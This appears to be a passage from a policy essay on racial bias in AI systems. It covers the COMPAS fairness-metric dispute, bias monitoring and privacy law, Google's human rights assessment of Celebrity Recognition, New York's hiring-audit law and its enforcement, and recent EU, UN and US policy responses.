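The dispute over the reoffending scores that Ashwini K.P. mentions shows how much a company's choice of bias measure matters. She does not identify the study behind her figure, but it matches an investigation she cites two paragraphs earlier, *Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues for the news organisation ProPublica.

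Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. They followed over 7,000 people for two years after their arrest in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups. Of the defendants with such a rating, 63 per cent of the Black ones and 59 per cent of the white ones did reoffend. Both sides had their figures right. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why they could disagree, using this identity:

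FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags as likely to.
- p is the base rate, the share of the whole group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people who reoffend whom the tool fails to flag.

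Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 for two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. Those 350 must be 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it also flags about 233 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 47 per cent.

In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The tool flags 210 of the 300 people who reoffend. It also flags 140 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of 20 per cent. The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups and it misses the same share of reoffenders, yet someone who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

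If base rates differ between groups and the tool produces some false positives, the groups cannot have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate all at once. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 20 per cent without changing its positive predictive value, the tool would have to flag only 30 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 70 per cent. The conflict disappears if prediction is perfect. Idemia's algorithm was close to perfect with clear photographs, but nobody can predict reoffending that well.

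In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending. These figures count new arrests rather than new crimes, so heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may have exaggerated the difference. A company that treats these base rates as accurate could therefore build the effects of past policing into its test of fairness.

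Northpointe's measure suits a judge who wants to know what a rating means. But if a wrong rating can keep someone in jail, there is a good case for prioritizing the false positive rate, because it captures the harm to people who would not have reoffended. It also fits the Convention's concern with discriminatory effects. At a minimum, a company should publish all four figures for each group, so outsiders can see which kind of equality it gave up.

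### Monitoring needs data on race

All of these figures require data on race, or at least estimates of it, but a tool can discriminate without receiving such data. *Thematic Report on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Racial Discrimination* (2024), the Australian Human Rights Commission's submission to Ashwini K.P., warns that a risk assessment tool could still use postcodes, which often indicate ethnic background. The health care algorithm also ignored race, and the researchers found its bias only because the hospital had recorded the race patients reported.

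Yet people may have good reasons not to want companies to hold this information. Ashwini K.P. notes that a breach of privacy can expose members of marginalised groups to discrimination or physical danger. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of data and prohibits its use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

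Ashwini K.P. addresses this tension in her recommendations to governments. She says that when they collect disaggregated data, they should let people identify their own race or ethnicity, take part in the collection, and know what happens to the data. She also asks for privacy and accountability. These conditions are sensible, but they don't cover what a company should do if most applicants decline to give their race or ethnicity, or if national law forbids asking.

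One solution is to test on volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers who described their own ethnicity and consented to the use of their pictures, so the police did not have to ask every suspect. But this was too few people to reveal differences in rare errors, and the laboratory still needed 180,000 custody photographs for the searches. Tests on volunteers also cannot show how a hiring tool treats the people who apply for a particular job.

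Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as first adopted, addresses the legal obstacle by allowing developers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share them with other organisations, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

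This exception did not cover deployers, although an employer is often better placed than a developer to ask applicants about their ethnicity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to deployers and to AI systems outside the high-risk category. The extension would make monitoring easier but would not require any company to ask about ethnicity.

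## What companies and governments have been observed to do

In October 2019 Google launched Celebrity Recognition, software that identifies famous people in films and broadcasts. A studio can use it to find every scene with a particular actor. Google had hired BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess the product's human rights risks under the Guiding Principles. BSR did so during the product's development, as Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee explain in *Google's Human Rights by Design*. BSR's public summary, *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), lets outsiders follow a good part of Google's due diligence on the product.

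BSR's main concern was how customers might use the software. Celebrity has no agreed definition, so the database might include children or people who never chose a public life. Some celebrities might not have given informed consent, and fame can expose people to harassment, especially when combined with characteristics such as race. A customer might also run the software on news or surveillance footage. BSR made recommendations about these risks, and *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (Barnes and Schwartz, 2019) described what Google did at launch.

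| BSR's recommendation | Google's launch statement |
|---|---|
| Define "celebrity" narrowly | A fixed list, mainly of actors and athletes, to which customers cannot add names |
| Let celebrities opt out | A request form |
| Choose customers carefully | Manual review of each customer and its intended use |
| Restrict the content customers may search | Professionally produced video only, with additional terms of service |
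| Discuss real uses and possible misuse with customers regularly | Not mentioned |

The assessment seems to have made a real difference to the product. But both accounts come from organisations with an interest in saying so, and Google might have adopted some of these limits anyway.

The consultation and the testing are much harder to judge. BSR says it consulted potentially affected people and independent experts, but the summary does not identify them or report what they said. BSR also did not review data on the product's accuracy, which Google handled separately. It warned that such software might recognise people of some races more accurately than others, but did not call for a test of this in its published recommendations. The need for such a test was well known, because *Gender Shades* had appeared the year before.

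Google also knew little about what customers did with the software after buying it. BSR expected celebrities to find it easier to complain to the media company than to Google, and suggested that media companies set up complaint procedures. This suggestion is sensible, but it leaves the companies that use the software to provide remedy.

### How companies consult people

The Google case involved an outside consultancy and a sensitive product, so it may not be typical. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Most survey questions were about one system the person had worked on.

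Companies mostly consulted people who could help them sell the product. In the survey, 58 per cent of respondents had involved typical users and 23 per cent had involved outside experts in the field. Although 28 per cent said their system affected the general public, only 4 per cent had involved the public. 32 per cent said their system affected people who do not use it, such as job applicants ranked by a hiring tool, but only 11 per cent had involved them.

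Companies also tended to consult people late. They most often used prototype and usability tests, after they had already chosen the product's purpose. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide what a system was for. One interviewee, who had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, said that management cared only about bad publicity. Consulting people this late fits poorly with Ashwini K.P.'s request for consultation, because people who first see a finished prototype can hardly change what it predicts.

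The survey has limits. Most respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in research, and they were mainly men in the United Kingdom. The researchers advertised the survey as being about stakeholder involvement, which may have attracted people who favour it, so the true rates could be lower. The figures above do not separate racial minorities from other affected people.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Before 2022 there was little evidence that companies involved users in this work. Since 2023 more studies have described companies asking users to help test and audit products, though companies still mostly do this late and through intermediaries such as user researchers.

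Fairness testing has also become more routine, but many people who do it lack the training. Some deleted sex from the data and assumed this removed the bias. Others ran all the fairness measures in a software package without understanding them, then defended the model with results they had picked. These findings are another reason to spend training time on practical skills. In finance, health care and human resources, where anti-discrimination laws already apply, companies often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone qualified to do it.

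Studies like these mostly record what employees say about their work. They cannot show whether consultation makes a product less biased, because that would require comparing products developed with and without it. Only two of the review's 161 studies used controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft, which is itself a developer.

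### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City requires some companies by law to monitor for bias. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain an independent bias audit every year for certain automated hiring and promotion tools. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool. Those that break the law can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day.

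The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of Black applicants and 50 per cent of white applicants, the most selected group, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. A tool with rates of 18 and 30 per cent would have the same ratio, although its gap in percentage points is smaller.

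American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone who sues under them, which gives employers a reason not to publish bad results.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how employers responded in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time.

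These numbers are low, but they do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some might not use such a tool at all. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives a score, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

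Other employers may not have heard of the law, may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have published the report somewhere the students did not find it. Some may have withheld a completed audit. Several auditors said in a related study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

The published results may therefore be better than typical. In the Cornell study, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. The difference between the two findings is smaller than it looks, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and one low ratio puts it in the 53 per cent.

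Missing data make even the published ratios hard to trust. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black, which gives a ratio of 0.8. If it also rejected 50 applicants of unknown race, all of whom were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would be about 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under this kind of worst-case assumption. The assumption is unlikely to be true, but the missing data leave the true ratios in some of the audits very uncertain.

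Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The law allows test data when there are too few real cases, and one auditor used randomly generated scores, which cannot show how a tool treats anyone. Employers may also pool their data with other employers that use the same tool. Job seekers who read these audits often cannot tell how the tool works at a particular company.

The city did little to find problems. The New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line,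 and 75 per cent never reached the department.

All 32 companies had published an audit, so the Comptroller's findings show that the city missed faults in published audits but don't measure how many employers illegally published none. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city saw no evidence of widespread violations and fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations. But the city declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Their firm sells these bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

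The law has led to the publication of over a hundred audits, which is a gain. A better version would require employers to send every audit to a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. It should also cover any tool that ranks or rejects applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. A missing audit would then mean that the employer either uses no such tool or is breaking the law.

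### What AI developers publish

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score the developers of the largest AI models out of 100 for what they disclose about matters such as their training data and their models' risks and effects on society.

*Transparency in AI is on the decline* (Stanford Report, 2025) reports that 13 companies scored an average of 40 in the December 2025 edition, down significantly from the year before. xAI and Midjourney each scored only 14 and disclosed nothing about their training data, according to the longer version on Stanford HAI's website. All 13 companies disclosed little or nothing about their models' effects on society.

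According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 14 companies submitted reports about themselves in 2024, but only seven did for the 2025 edition. The researchers compiled the other six reports, including those on Anthropic and xAI, from public information. Developers seem to respond when outsiders score them publicly, as the companies in *Gender Shades* did, but here the improvement did not last.

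The index measures how much companies disclose, so a company could score well and still sell a biased model. It also covers models that their developers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

Some developers publish results from tests for racial bias. In 2025, OpenAI reported results for GPT-5 and Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.5 on BBQ, a test made up of short stories about people from different groups, followed by questions. Some stories give too little information to answer the question, and a biased model tends to guess in line with a stereotype. The test is useful, but a model could do well on it and still rank CVs unfairly. An employer would learn more from impact ratios for a realistic hiring task.

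### Replies to the report and European law

Governments discussed Ashwini K.P.'s report at the Human Rights Council on 8 July 2024. The European Union's delegation agreed in *Interactive dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2024) that poor data, badly designed algorithms and deliberate misuse can all lead to racial discrimination. It pointed to the AI Act, which the EU had already adopted, and announced nothing new.

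Australia said that training data must be representative and that AI development teams must be diverse, according to DFAT's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2024). Ashwini K.P. had not asked companies for either. Australia also said it was exploring "mandatory guardrails" for companies, but its national AI plan, published in December 2025, relied mainly on existing laws. Brazil, speaking for Latin American countries, stressed the need for disaggregated data, as ISHR's *HRC56* (2024) reports. None of these replies is evidence that her report changed a government's policy.

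The AI Act is the most developed law of the three, but its main protections against discrimination do not apply yet. It classifies many uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to examine their data for bias, manage risks and make human oversight possible. Public bodies and some companies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy these systems.

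The EU planned to apply most of these duties from August 2026. It has since postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Nobody can yet tell whether the duties work. They will be narrower than the due diligence law Ashwini K.P. wants, which would cover all AI.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, is closer to the Guiding Principles. It requires large companies to look for human rights harms in their own operations and among their business partners, and to act on what they find. The EU weakened it in early 2026. It now applies only to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. Companies do not have to comply until July 2029.

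Even then, the directive will do little about discrimination by a developer's customers. After a sale, it mainly covers distribution, transport and storage, not how the customer uses the product. If an employer used a hiring tool to reject Black applicants, the tool's developer would probably have no duty under the directive to investigate. Under the Guiding Principles, by contrast, a developer should address harms directly linked to its products.

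### The Human Rights Council's resolution

The Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights, on 6 October 2026. Thirteen states sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. Yuval Shany, a law professor, summarises the resolution in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. He welcomes it but thinks it "falls short in several ways".

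In the preamble, the Council lists discrimination, including profiling, among the risks of AI, and includes victims of racism among the people AI may harm. It also calls for human rights due diligence and effective remedies. These points are close to Ashwini K.P.'s concerns, and the Council refers in general to the work of its independent experts, but that is not enough to show that her report influenced the text.

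The resolution's operative paragraphs, which set out what states should do, are cautious. The Council calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and to take "appropriate measures" against harm, but it lets them decide what is appropriate given their national circumstances. A government could accept all this without requiring any company to test for racial bias. The resolution may still help campaigners, who can point out that no member of the Council asked for a vote on it.

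### The United States goes the other way

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on different groups without proof of intent. The order is almost the opposite of Ashwini K.P.'s position. The United States is a party to the Convention on racial discrimination, whose definition of discrimination covers effects as well as purposes.

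In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In it, he condemns building concepts such as "unconscious bias", "intersectionality" and "systemic racism" into AI models. Ashwini K.P. relies on all three concepts in her work.

The order rests on the argument that adjusting AI for racial diversity makes its output false. A good example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Black and Asian people when users asked for images of historical groups that were white. Google admitted that it had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for cases where this was plainly wrong, and it suspended the feature. In December 2025 Trump extended the argument to state laws, complaining in another order that Colorado's law against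 algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

This is a fair criticism of what Google did, but it is weak when applied to most of Ashwini K.P.'s recommendations. A bias audit does not change a system's outputs. The improvements to facial recognition and the health care algorithm reduced bias by correcting mistakes, not by distorting results. Opponents of "woke AI" should also want companies to test for bias in favour of Black applicants, such as the bias found in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment.

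The criticism is stronger where groups differ in the outcome a tool predicts, as they did in the recorded data on reoffending. Equalising false positive rates in such cases can mean treating people with the same estimated risk differently. A company might have good reasons to do this, but it should be open about the choice. Trump's July order also favours openness to some extent, since it lets suppliers disclose a model's instructions and test results to show that they are not hiding ideological judgments.

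Some states have continued to regulate discriminatory effects. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for race and other protected characteristics. From October 2027, a Connecticut law will require employers to tell people about automated tools. It does not require bias audits, but courts may take an employer's anti-bias testing into account, which gives employers some reason to test.

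Technology companies have meanwhile cut back their diversity programmes. Meta announced the end of several in January 2025, before Trump took office, and cited a changing legal and political climate. Google dropped its targets for hiring people from underrepresented groups the following month. It said it was reviewing its programmes in light of court decisions and Trump's orders on federal contractors. Both decisions came months before the order on "woke AI", so that order cannot have caused them. The cutbacks make it less likely that the companies will build the diverse teams Australia called for, but they do not show whether the companies also test their products less for racial bias.
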